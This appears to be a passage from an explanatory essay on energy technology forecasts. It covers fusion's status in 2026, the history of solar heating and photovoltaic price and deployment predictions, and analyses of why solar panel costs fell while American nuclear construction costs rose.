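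### Where fusion stands in 2026

NIF's first successful shot had a gain of 1.5. In April 2025, another shot released 8.6 megajoules from a 2.1-megajoule laser pulse, a gain of 4.13. But the laser draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility as a whole is still far from breaking even. Böhnlein and colleagues say a laser power plant would need about 100 megajoules per shot.

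Assembly of ITER is going better than its history would suggest. Workers installed the sixth of the nine sections of its plasma chamber almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November 2026, and Xinhua's *Construction of the world's largest "artificial sun" on track* (2026) reports that the last two should be in place by the second quarter of 2027. ITER's goal is a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity. A later machine is meant to do that, so fusion power from the public programme is unlikely before the 2040s.

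Private companies promise fusion power much sooner. Marshall (2026) reports in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* that the industry has raised $14.2 billion from investors since 2021 and that its first company has gone public. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC, which can be much smaller than ITER because it uses stronger magnets. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes Commonwealth's latest funding round as the industry's largest since the company's own $1.8 billion round in 2021.

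The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in August that SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). On the company's blog, Shankland (2026) predicts in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to reach net energy. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC for 2027 and note that its schedule, like ITER's, has slipped since 2022. SPARC is still a good test because the milestone is clear and the date is close. If it works as designed, it would beat the tokamak record of the 1990s by a factor of about eight.

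Helion Energy, which has made the boldest promise, plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). In 2021 the company said it would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it missed that date. Another company, Pacific Fusion, has only recently broken ground on a test facility in New Mexico.

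Published results give some reason for caution about all these dates. The highest triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for a private company's machine is 6.3 × 10¹⁸, from the British company Tokamak Energy in 2022. That is about a thousandth of the threshold, and roughly what government laboratories had reached in the late 1970s. The machine was small, and the companies can draw on fifty years of public research, so they may well move faster than the laboratories did. But to meet these dates, they would have to go from that level to a working power station in less than a decade.

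### What fusion electricity might cost

Engineers have been estimating the cost of fusion power since the 1970s, though nobody can measure it yet. Böhnlein and colleagues gathered 56 of these studies and converted their figures to 2018 dollars. For each type of plant, they then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing construction and upkeep costs at random from the range in the studies. For the tenth plant of its kind, the average levelized cost of electricity was $110.3 per megawatt-hour for laser and similar designs, $114.6 for magnetic designs, and $143.9 for hybrids of the two. The first magnetic plant would be much more expensive, with a median of $206.7.

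Allowing for inflation, $114.6 is about $145 today. The illustrative figure for an American solar plant, at the same 7% interest rate, was about $68. A fusion plant could run at night, which has some value, but it would start with a large cost disadvantage. Cutting the interest rate to 5% or 3% lowered the estimates by 19% to 38%, because nearly all the money is spent on building the plant.

These figures also depend on costs falling quickly. Böhnlein and colleagues say in their abstract that the estimates imply learning rates above 30%, but their detailed results average 30% for laser designs, 19.5% for magnetic ones and 20.7% for hybrids. The magnetic figure is consistent with the studies' average construction costs, which are $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so the cost must fall by about 20% with each doubling.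 The laser figure is weaker because none of the studies estimated the cost of a first laser plant. Böhnlein and colleagues had to assume that it would cost 30% more than a first magnetic one, and a higher starting cost produces a higher learning rate.

Even a rate of 20% is at the top of the expert survey's range and above fission's historical rates. At 8%, the bottom of that range, the tenth magnetic plant would cost about $9,500 per kilowatt. That is more than the EIA's current figure for a fission reactor, even before adjusting for inflation.

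Böhnlein and colleagues think the studies are too optimistic and that fusion will probably cost much more than existing technologies. Their simulation can't prove this, because it only shows the spread of the studies' estimates. Most of the studies also date from 1985 to 2015, before companies began designing smaller machines around stronger magnets. But American fission cost two to three times the early estimates, even though engineers already knew how to build the reactors.

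## Solar energy: heating was forecast, panels succeeded

Before the 1980s, most people who forecast a large role for solar energy mainly meant heat. They expected rooftop collectors to warm rooms and water, and many of those who also expected solar electricity thought it would come from steam plants heated by mirrors. For about fifty years after their invention, photovoltaic panels cost far too much for anything except specialized uses.

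### Thirteen million solar-heated buildings

In 1951 President Truman asked a commission under William Paley, head of the broadcaster CBS, to find out whether the United States would run short of raw materials. The Paley Commission's June 1952 report included a chapter on solar energy by Palmer Putnam, an engineer who had built a giant wind turbine in Vermont.

Putnam estimated how many buildings could use solar heating by 1975. About 30% of the homes built by then would be too far north. Perhaps half of the rest would be small or isolated buildings, which were suited to solar heating. If architects could also design apartment blocks for it, he wrote, "the maximum plausible market may be more than 13 million installations". Each would cost $2,000 to $3,000, and together they would support about 10% of the national energy system. This estimate is an upper bound, because Putnam did not say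 how many owners would buy a system. *What Did The Paley Commision Report Actually Say About Nuclear Power?*, a blog post by Sovietologist (2008), reprints the passage.

Later writers dropped that qualification. *Solar Power* (Bradley, 2015) quotes a 1974 book in which the energy writer Wilson Clark said the report "predicted" 13 million systems by 1975. By 2008 the anti-nuclear campaigner Harvey Wasserman had raised the number to 15 million. He also said that the commission had urged the country to go solar, and that President Eisenhower had then chosen nuclear power instead. Beyond Nuclear International's *The solar world we might have had* (2023) still treats the chapter as a lost opportunity. But the commission was not choosing between solar and nuclear power, since it expected atomic energy to become very important some day and warned only that military needs might limit its effect for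 the next 25 years.

In January 1976, Recher (1976), in *Solar Energy Just Around the Corner*, counted just over 200 American homes that used sunlight for heating or cooling. Putnam's upper bound was about 65,000 times higher. The architectural historian Anthony Denzer, in *Solar Futures*, notes that solar energy's share in 1975 was too small for national statistics to measure. (Such statistics also miss some uses altogether, such as the sunlight that dries clothes on a line.)

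The low price of competing fuels, as well as the price of the equipment, helps explain why solar heating failed. A builder in Tucson, Arizona, was charging $5,000 to $6,000 extra for a house with solar heating, or about $2,500 to $3,000 in 1952 dollars, which is within Putnam's range. The savings would repay the buyer in 11 years compared with electric heating, but in 62 years compared with natural gas. The Paley Commission had wanted new energy sources ready by 1975 because it feared that energy would become more expensive. Instead, American oil prices fell by 37% after inflation between 1948 and 1972 (Hayes, 1977, in *Energy*). Cheap gas had also replaced most of the solar water heaters in Florida and California. Miami alone had about 50,000 of them in the early 1950s.

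Higher fuel prices and tax credits then revived the business. *Solar Industry Profile* shows that shipments to American customers rose from 1.3 million square feet of collectors in 1974 to 19 million in 1985. The federal tax credit for homeowners expired at the end of that year, and shipments fell by half in 1986. By 2001, 96% of the collector area shipped was for swimming pools, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Only 70,000 square feet was for heating rooms, enough for 100 to 200 houses.

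Solar water heaters did much better abroad. Hayes counted more than two million sold in Japan by 1977, and China later installed far more. But heating rooms with solar collectors, the use Putnam based his estimate on, has never become common in the United States.

### The Bell Labs cell

On 25 April 1954, Bell Telephone Laboratories showed reporters a silicon cell that turned 6% of sunlight into electricity. The *New York Times* put it on the front page the next day, as SPIE's *Gerald Pearson* describes. *U.S. News and World Report* suggested in a story called "Fuel Unlimited" that silicon cells might provide more power than all the world's coal, oil and uranium (PowerPulse's *On Earth Day April 22 You Can Also Celebrate Sun Day* quotes both reports).

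*Scientific American* was more cautious. In a news item that Musser reprints in *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, the magazine said the cell was unlikely to replace large power plants, because a 30,000-kilowatt installation would cover some 100 acres. Bell expected to use the cell for rural telephones. The magazine's forecast was good for the next half-century, but land was not the main obstacle. A government advisory group later calculated that panels on 0.14% of the country's land could have generated all the electricity it used in 1969.

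The main obstacle was price. Farmer and Lafond, citing the solar historian John Perlin, report that a one-watt cell cost $256 in 1956. A later account by Perlin, in *Saved By the Space Race*, gives $286. The higher figure fits a calculation made that year by Daryl Chapin, one of the cell's inventors, that an array for an average house would cost $1,430,000, which is exactly 5,000 watts at $286 each. Chapin concluded that solar cells could not yet compete commercially.

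At that price a kilowatt of cells cost $286,000. Seven years later General Electric sold the Oyster Creek reactor for $132 per kilowatt, over 2,000 times less, and a reactor also runs at night. Bell's researchers raised the cells' efficiency from 6% to about 11% within two years, but physicists put the limit for a cell made of one material at about 25%, only about four times the efficiency of the first cell. Any further saving had to come from cheaper manufacturing, and in 1956 nobody had a record of manufacturing costs to extrapolate from. It was therefore reasonable for forecasters to leave panels out of the bulk power supply.

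They were also living at a time of great enthusiasm for the atom. Months before Bell's announcement, RCA had presented an "atomic battery", a silicon cell that ran on radiation from strontium-90. It produced about a millionth as much power as Bell's cell. Perlin reports that RCA closed the blinds for a public demonstration because sunlight would have overwhelmed the strontium. (The story comes from an interview with one of the scientists many years later.)

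### Satellites, buoys and telephone relays

Bell tried its cells on a rural telephone line in Georgia in 1955 and 1956. The cells worked but were too expensive for the company to install more. Other early customers put them in toys and transistor radios. In 1955 Gordon Raisbeck, a colleague of Chapin's, wrote that the cell would probably be most useful for "jobs the need for which we have not felt", which was a better forecast than most of the newspapers made.

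The first such job was in space. A satellite needs little power but must carry its whole supply, and chemical batteries ran down within weeks. Hans Ziegler, a power expert with the US Army Signal Corps, persuaded the satellite programme to try solar cells. Vanguard I went into orbit in March 1958 with two radios. The battery-powered one was silent within three weeks, while the solar-powered one transmitted for six years. That summer the Soviet scientist Yevgeniy Fedorov correctly predicted, without giving a date, that solar cells would become the main source of power in space.

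The military and NASA would pay almost any price, which kept the manufacturers in business. "On their own commercially, they wouldn't have gotten anyplace," Joseph Loferski, a pioneer of the field, told Perlin. But the space market was tiny and did little to make cells cheap. In 1972 American factories still produced only 50 to 70 kilowatts of cells a year, enough for about a dozen of Chapin's houses. Most research went into making cells lighter, more efficient and more resistant to radiation for use on satellites.

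Remote sites on Earth gave manufacturers a reason to cut prices. Leslie Hoffman, whose company held the licence for Bell's cell, had described this market in the 1950s. A telephone relay in the desert needed little electricity, but someone had to haul batteries or petrol to it, so solar cells had to compete on price with those trips rather than with a power station. By 1972 they were powering harbour lights, microwave relays and emergency telephones on highways, and some of these systems had worked for more than nine years. Another early installation was at a Park Service toilet in Yellowstone, and Time's *The Gift from the Sun* (1975) also lists digital watches and remote weather stations.

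### What the experts expected in 1972

According to Time, many people still saw solar energy as "a form of permissible idiocy" in the mid-1960s. Federal spending on solar research then rose from $1 million to almost $180 million in six years. One of the first official studies was *An Assessment of Solar Energy as a National Energy Resource* (1972), which the Solar Energy Panel, a group of nearly forty scientists and engineers, wrote for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA.

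They thought that, with enough research, solar energy could provide up to 35% of the heating and cooling of American buildings by 2020, along with 30% of the country's gas, 10% of its liquid fuel and 20% of its electricity. They counted wind, plant matter and ocean heat as solar energy. They expected solar heating to reach the public within five years and solar electricity within 10 to 15.

The forecast of when solar energy would first produce electricity was right, because California had both photovoltaic and mirror-and-steam plants by the mid-1980s. The forecast for 2020 was partly right. Wind and solar together supplied about 12% of American electricity that year, a little over half of the group's upper figure. Solar heating and gas made from plants supplied very little.

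The group could not tell which kind of solar electricity would win. It estimated that each of four options would have 10% of the electricity market in 2020 if developers made it competitive: photovoltaic plants on the ground, others in orbit that would beam power down, wind turbines, and plants that used the temperature difference between warm and cold seawater. It gave mirror-and-steam plants only 5%, but proposed spending the most on them, $1,130 million over 15 years compared with $780 million for photovoltaics. Nobody has yet built a power station in orbit, and seawater plants are still experimental.

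The group was more perceptive about price. It said that silicon cells would have to become at least 100 times cheaper, and expected much of the saving to come from a million-fold increase in production. That increase is about twenty doublings, so a hundredfold fall in price would mean a drop of roughly 21% per doubling. (A true learning rate would use cumulative production, not annual.) Annual production has since grown about ten-million-fold, and the price has fallen by much more than a factor of 100.

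### The solar advice in the 1973 energy plan

In June 1973 President Nixon asked Dixy Lee Ray, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, for a five-year plan to spend $10 billion on energy research. Sixteen groups of officials each reviewed one field. The solar group, whose chairman came from the National Science Foundation, recommended just over $1 billion and said a viable programme needed at least $400 million. The final plan gave solar energy $200 million.

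Perlin later called this "Solargate". CleanTechnica's *Nixon’s Solargate* (2015) quotes his complaint that about half of the $10 billion went to fission and fusion and only $36 million to photovoltaics. The GAO investigated in 1974 at a senator's request. The sixteen groups' minimum requests came to $12 billion, so a committee of eight federal officials had to make large cuts. The officials who spoke to the GAO said they cut solar research mainly because they thought that most of it would bring benefits only after 1985, that it would supply too little energy, and that the field could not absorb money so fast. In late 1973 the government expected to spend only about $13 million on solar research in the 1974 budget year, and the solar group wanted $106 million for 1975.

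The Commission's staff did not impose the cut. Its two members on the committee each proposed $150 million for solar energy, as did the members from the Interior and Commerce departments. Ray later moved $600 million from nuclear to non-nuclear research, but none of it went to solar.

Even so, solar research did badly compared with other fields. The total budget was 40% below the groups' main recommendations, while the solar budget was 81% below. Photovoltaics received $35.8 million instead of $247.7 million, less than the solar group's stated minimum of $57.2 million.

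The senator's staff also had trouble getting the solar group's report. The GAO found that the Commission's document room hadn't logged it, but 6 of 17 other documents the auditors checked hadn't been logged either, so the omission looks more like poor filing than a cover-up.

The solar group thought photovoltaics could produce competitive power by 1990 and make up more than 7% of American generating capacity by 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 0.02%, and it did not pass 7% until about 2021. In its draft environmental study of the breeder reactor, the Commission expected solar energy to have little potential as a major source of electricity for several decades, and thought only the solar heating of buildings might become important before 2000. One member of the solar group told the GAO that solar enthusiasts had written one document and nuclear enthusiasts the other, using mostly the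 same information. The nuclear enthusiasts were right that solar electricity would take decades, but wrong about heating and about their own breeder.

### Goals and promises for 2000

In 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Commission's successor in energy research, expected solar power to supply no more than 1% of American energy over the next 25 years and less than 25% by 2020, according to Time. Solar stayed well below both limits. In 2001 it supplied less than 0.1% of the energy Americans used, or 64 trillion British thermal units (Btu), according to pv magazine's *US clean energy use hits 80 year high, says EIA*.

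Most other forecasters were far more optimistic. Walter Morrow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in December 1973 that solar energy could supply 13% of the country's needs by 2000 and 26% by 2020 if the country spent about $300 billion. It did not spend that much, and solar supplied 0.06% in 2004, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jump-Starting Solar Energy* (2007). In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality said that a quarter of American energy could be solar by 2000, a goal it called "optimistic but achievable", as Denzer records. In June 1979 President Carter set a goal of 20% by 2000.

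Forecasts from the late 1970s usually counted hydroelectric dams and burning wood as solar. By this definition, the United States already got 5.5% of its energy from solar sources in 1977 (4.2 of 76 quadrillion Btu), according to figures in the magazine Resources. The share in 2000 was about 6%. Of the forecasts, a review by several government departments came closest, with about 8% in its base case.

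Carter's record was more mixed than his goal suggests. Federal spending on solar energy rose from $35 million in 1974 to about $500 million in 1978. But he refused to set up a large government programme to buy photovoltaic panels. CleanTechnica's *Arrested Development* (2016), which strongly favours solar power, quotes him telling Congress that it was "still too early to concentrate on commercialization". Japan and Germany later created large markets for panels in other ways.

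Outside government, the best-known advocate was the physicist Amory Lovins. In 1976 he described a "soft path" of efficiency and small renewable sources, and sketched a future in which those sources supplied nearly all American energy by about 2025. Denis Hayes, who had organised the first Earth Day, thought renewable sources could supply 40% of the world's energy by 2000 and 75% by 2025, up from about a fifth. He admitted that this would take an unprecedented worldwide effort, and said any obstacles would be political, not technical. His conditional forecast about photovoltaic cells was better. He said they would be the most attractive source of solar electricity if their cost fell as expected.

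In 1973, when solar cells cost about $50 a watt, researchers proposed programmes to bring the price down to between 10 and 30 cents by 1986. The official programme, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran from 1975, aimed for 50 cents a watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars. A solar engineer who told Congress in 1976 that cells would be competitive by 1986 later wrote on the website of Standard Solar, a developer, that he was "off by about 30 years". He partly blames the Reagan administration, which cut the programme heavily in 1981. He also admits that most of the new types of cell that looked promising in 1976 came to nothing. Silicon is still the best material, as it was then.

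The table gives separate date and direction scores for the main forecasts and goals. The direction score shows whether the predicted use was growing towards its predicted role by 2025, even if late.

| Forecast or goal | What it expected | Outcome | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF/NASA Solar Energy Panel, 1972 | Up to 20% of US electricity and 35% of building heating and cooling by 2020 | About 12% of electricity, including wind; very little heating | Too early | Right for electricity, wrong for heating |
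| Solar group, 1973 | Photovoltaics above 7% of US capacity by 2000 | About 0.02% | About 20 years too early | Right |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | Little solar electricity for several decades; perhaps significant heating by 2000 | Little of either by 2000 | Right for electricity | Wrong for heating |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, 1975 | At most 1% of US energy by 2000 and less than 25% by 2020 | Under 0.1%, then about 1% | Right | Limits too loose to tell |
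| Government price target for 1986 | 50 cents a watt in 1975 dollars | Reached around 2010 | About 24 years too early | Right |
| Lovins, 1976 | Nearly all US energy from renewables by about 2025 | Less than a tenth | Far too early | Right, but slow |
| Hayes, 1977 | 40% of world energy by 2000 and 75% by 2025 | Still about a fifth | Far too early | Little movement so far |
| Council on Environmental Quality, 1978 | 25% of US energy by 2000 | About 6% | Far too early | Right, but slow |
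| Carter's goal, 1979 | 20% of US energy by 2000 | About 6% | Missed | Right, but slow |

Forecasts of solar-heated homes were too high even over short periods. The research firm Arthur D. Little expected more than a million American homes to use solar energy for heating, cooling or electricity by 1985. The consulting firm Decisions and Designs, Incorporated estimated that 1.1 million homes would have both solar heating and solar hot water by that year, on favourable assumptions about cost. Each house needed at least a dozen collectors, or about 300 square feet, so 1.1 million houses would have needed about 330 million square feet. American customers received only 153 million square feet of collectors from 1974 to 1985, including those for swimming pools.

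In 1979 the Department of Energy expected 41% of new buildings in 2000 to be "passive solar", meaning that their windows and walls would collect and store heat without pumps or fans (Denzer). It expected tax credits to raise the share to 48%, but such buildings remained rare.

### Seventy years of prices and installations

Solar panel prices fell gradually at first, then very quickly. The prices below are not adjusted for inflation, and the more recent ones are rounded because surveys disagree.

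| Year | Price of cells or panels per watt | World capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $256 or $286 | Almost none |
| 1973 | About $50 | Less than 0.001 |
| 2000 | About $4 | About 1 |
| 2008 | About $4 | About 15 |
| 2013 | $0.82 | About 140 |
| 2025 | About $0.10 | More than 2,300 |

Farmer and Lafond calculate that the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10% a year from 1980. It then fell by about 18% a year from 2013 to 2025, making panels roughly 26,000 times cheaper than in 1956.

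For most of this time, the market depended on customers without a grid connection or on government subsidies. American buyers installed only 89 megawatts of panels from 1982 to 1995. Annual sales fell from 10.7 megawatts in 1983 to 3.0 in 1987, so a forecaster who extrapolated this decline in the late 1980s would have expected the industry to disappear.

Japan created the first large market for solar panels on houses. Its manufacturers had been putting small solar cells in pocket calculators since about 1980. In 1994 the government began paying around half the cost of rooftop systems, then reduced the subsidy as prices fell. By about 2000 Japan was making and installing more panels than any other country.

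Germany then paid for the electricity instead of the equipment. A 2000 law required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for twenty years, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. That was several times the market price, so a homeowner with a bank loan could expect a profit. Demand rose so fast that refined silicon ran short, and panel prices hardly fell between 2000 and 2008. From 2010 to 2012, Germany installed more than 7 gigawatts a year.

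Chinese companies grew by selling panels to Germany and its neighbours, and China had become the largest producer by about 2008. It introduced a fixed price for solar electricity in 2011, as European governments were cutting theirs, and became the largest market in 2013. China accounted for more than half of the panels installed in 2025.

In *Photovoltaics*, Stone (1993) had given a condition for this expansion instead of a date. He expected panels to generate power in bulk once their electricity cost less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 16 cents in 2013 money. Farmer and Lafond cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that the average cost in 2013 was 17.7 cents. World solar capacity has grown more than fifteenfold since 2013, so Stone's threshold was very useful, although nobody could have used it in 1993 to predict when the cost would fall that far.

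### Official forecasts after 2000

Once solar power began to grow quickly, official forecasters made the opposite mistake. The IEA's 2009 *World Energy Outlook* projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, up from about 23 at the time. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years early, and installed more than two and a half times that capacity in 2025 alone.

The IEA could fairly defend this edition as a scenario rather than a forecast, because it assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and add no new ones, whereas several of them, especially China, greatly increased their support. But through most of the 2010s, the IEA's main scenarios had the world installing panels at roughly the current rate for many years, while installations kept rising. After several editions had been too low in the same way, the assumptions needed correcting. Governments and investors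 were also using the figures as forecasts, whatever the IEA called them.

Past failures could mislead sceptics too. In 2015 Bradley compiled decades of unfulfilled solar promises to argue that the industry no longer deserved the help given to new industries. Many of his examples were fair. Lovins had said in 1986 that wind and solar would be competitive in "one to three years", and in 1994 the energy company Enron promised solar electricity at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in about two years. But under the heading "hype" Bradley also included a 2011 prediction by Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, that wind and solar would compete with new fossil-fuel plants without subsidy, perhaps before the end of the decade. By 2020 they could do so in much of the United States, at least on levelized cost.

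## Why solar costs fell and nuclear costs rose

Solar panels cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012 (both in 2015 dollars), while each generation of American reactors cost more than the last. The usual explanation is that panels are small and identical, so manufacturers have had far more chances to improve them than reactor builders have had. Subsidies and safety rules also made a difference, and researchers have tried to measure how much.

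### Counting the doublings

How far costs fall depends on the learning rate and the number of doublings of capacity. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite a fall of about 20% per doubling for solar panels since the 1970s. For fission, Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, re-analysed the overnight costs that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had collected for seven countries. Lang found that costs fell by 24% per doubling of world capacity until the late 1960s and then rose by 23% per doubling.

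| | World capacity (GW) | Doublings | Learning rate | Final cost ÷ starting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels, 1973 to 2025 | 0.001 to 2,300 | 21 | 20% | 0.009 |
| Fission, before the reversal | 1 to 32 | 5 | 24% | 0.25 |
| Fission, from the reversal to 2015 | 32 to 497 | 4 | −23% | 2.3 |

(The fission rows count a reactor's capacity from the start of construction.) Panel prices fell by more than the table implies, from about $50 a watt to $0.10. They fell by a factor of 500 even before adjusting for inflation, or about 26% per doubling. The 20% figure comes mostly from data that end before the steep fall after 2008.

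Counting in gigawatts hides how many more units the solar industry has made than the nuclear industry. The 349 reactors in Lovering's dataset were 58% of all those ever built, so the world had completed about 600, which is nine doublings from the first one. At 400 watts per panel, 2,300 gigawatts of solar is almost 6 billion panels, or 32 doublings.

But a small number of doublings only limits how far costs can fall, so something else must have made reactor costs rise. If builders had kept up the early 24% reduction per doubling through all nine doublings of capacity, a reactor would have ended up at about 8% of its starting cost.

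### Why small products might improve faster

Jessika Trancik, who later co-wrote the main cost studies of both solar panels and reactors, compared the two technologies in 2006. She argued that a limited public budget can speed up innovation more effectively in a small-scale technology than in one that has to be built at the size of a power station. At the EIA's current estimate, one 1,200-megawatt reactor costs $10 billion, and the builder waits about six years to find out whether a design change worked. A panel factory can change one production step and measure the result almost immediately.

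Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, put less weight on size and sort technologies by how complex the design is and how much each copy has to be customised for its site. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested testing complexity by asking whether changing one component means changing others. A phone can take a bigger battery at the same voltage with no other changes, but longer blades might bring down a wind turbine. Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, while nuclear reactors are complex and need a lot of work on site. Biomass plants, another of the 12 technologies compared, burn wood or crop waste and vary with the local fuel. Their cost has stayed high, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university.

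Schmidt added that a product can be too simple to improve much. A stone axe takes about five steps to make. A solar panel has a simple design, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers cut the cost of many of them, for example by slicing the silicon thinner.

This explanation is plausible, but researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or customisation, and Malhotra and Schmidt call for better methods. Someone who already knows that solar panels became cheap may be too quick to classify them as simple.

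Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared the unit sizes of many energy technologies with their learning rates and found that smaller ones tended to learn faster. Unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in learning rates, both before and after they removed the savings from making each unit bigger. They also studied 350 power projects and found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but to fall for solar and wind farms, which grow by adding copies of the same unit.

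This correlation leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and it doesn't show that small size caused the faster learning. To find causes, researchers have to break down the cost of a particular product.

### What made panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a panel. In simplified form it is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + labour, electricity and equipment) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without defects)

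They filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012 and calculated what each change had contributed. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that panels turned into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. The contribution of that change is an average of the cost over the period, about $12.30 a watt, multiplied by the logarithm of 13 ÷ 8, which is 0.49. The result is about $6 of the total fall of $25, or 24%. (The logarithm is there so that the contributions add up to the total, which simple percentages don't do when several things change at once.)

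| Change | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger cells | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% |
| Other | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then asked what caused these changes. For the whole period, they attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing, meaning small improvements that come from repeating routine production. The split involves some judgement. For instance, they divided the savings on other materials equally between research and scale, and factory practice may have helped reduce the use of silicon.

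Even so, the 7% figure weakens the idea that panels became cheap because workers made so many of them. Large output seems to have helped more by funding research and bigger factories. A typical factory's annual output of panels grew almost 200-fold between 1980 and 2012. Under Kavlak and colleagues' assumption about scale, that growth alone would cut the cost of labour, electricity and equipment per panel to about a quarter.

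Reactor builders had to seek most of their economies of scale by making each reactor larger. In 1967 American utilities were ordering plants about four times as large as the biggest in operation. If the same rule applied to reactors, that jump would have cut the cost per kilowatt by a third. The largest reactors today produce about 1,700 megawatts, so there was little room to grow after that. By contrast, a panel factory can grow a thousandfold without making the panel harder to design.

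### How much did subsidies contribute?

Governments created much of the demand for panels while they were still expensive. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that did this, such as Germany's fixed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. They add the 22% from scale, the 7% from learning by doing and half of the 59% from research. They include half of the research share because they assume that companies paid for half the research and did so because the market was growing. If company research had achieved nothing, the policies' share would be about 30%.

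The 60% is probably too high for the early years, when many buyers had no grid connection and wanted panels anyway. Part of the fall in cost came from outside the solar industry, mainly from makers of computer chips, who had learned to produce and slice pure silicon. Kavlak and colleagues attribute at most 23% of the fall to these outside sources.

Subsidies don't reliably lower costs, though. American reactors also received a lot of public help, including research money and a legal limit on what their owners would have to pay after an accident.

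Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* objects that the solar subsidies were expensive, and that the price of panels shouldn't be compared with the cost of building reactors. The second point is fair. At the world price of $0.10 a watt, panels account for only $100 of the $1,484 per kilowatt that the EIA gives for a whole solar plant, though American buyers pay more for them. But whole solar plants have also become much cheaper, as Dardour and colleagues' learning rates show.

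### What made American reactors more expensive

A similar study of reactors, which Trancik also co-wrote, found almost the reverse. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% for 107 American plants, so the cost more than doubled each time the country's cumulative capacity doubled. They then looked at designs separately, in case combining them had hidden progress within each one. Costs rose for all four of the standard designs that American utilities had built in quantity, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

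A study of why nuclear construction costs rose divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. The reactor was nominally the same, but it took many more people to design, manage and inspect the work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked most closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Between 1976 and 1987 its design did not change, but workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. In a survey at six sites, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled time, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew. Productivity also fell in the rest of the American construction industry, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear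 construction.

After 1987, design changes added cost. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor uses natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, which leaves operators less to do but requires a free-standing steel shell five times as thick. Westinghouse also had large sections of the plant made in factories, which should have saved labour. But crews at Vogtle in Georgia and at an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

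### The dispute over regulation

Lang thinks the rise in nuclear costs was avoidable. The early learning rate was as good as solar's, the reversal was abrupt, and South Korea, which started building in 1972, achieved a learning rate of 33%. Lang does not investigate the causes, but suggests that the root cause was probably public concern about safety, which the anti-nuclear movement encouraged, and the regulations that followed. If the early rate had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881 (in 2010 dollars).

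There is good evidence that regulation raised costs. The productivity of nuclear construction fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, Cooper (2012) analysed 251 planned or completed American reactors and found that stricter safety rules were associated with longer construction, higher costs and more cancellations. Cooper is a critic of nuclear power, so critics and supporters agree on this point.

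They disagree about whether the rules were necessary. In Cooper's account, utilities ordered large reactors before anyone had tested them properly, and regulators wrote hundreds of rules in the 1970s as experience exposed the problems. If so, early plants cost less partly because they were not yet safe enough. Cooper's statistics can't settle this. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the rules from them, because the number of rules rose steadily along with many other things that affect costs.

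Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the containment's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and similar staff interfering with work on site. The total effect of safety was probably larger, because it also influenced the new design and contributed to some of the delays. But the containment makes up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and regulators had little to do with missing tools.

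The collapse in orders, which some people also blame, came too late to have caused the reversal. By Lang's own figures, construction starts began to slow five to ten years after costs had started to rise. The collapse did disperse experienced crews and suppliers, which may have made recovery harder. Cooper found that costs were higher when the industry was busier, which suggests that the boom in orders caused some of the increase.

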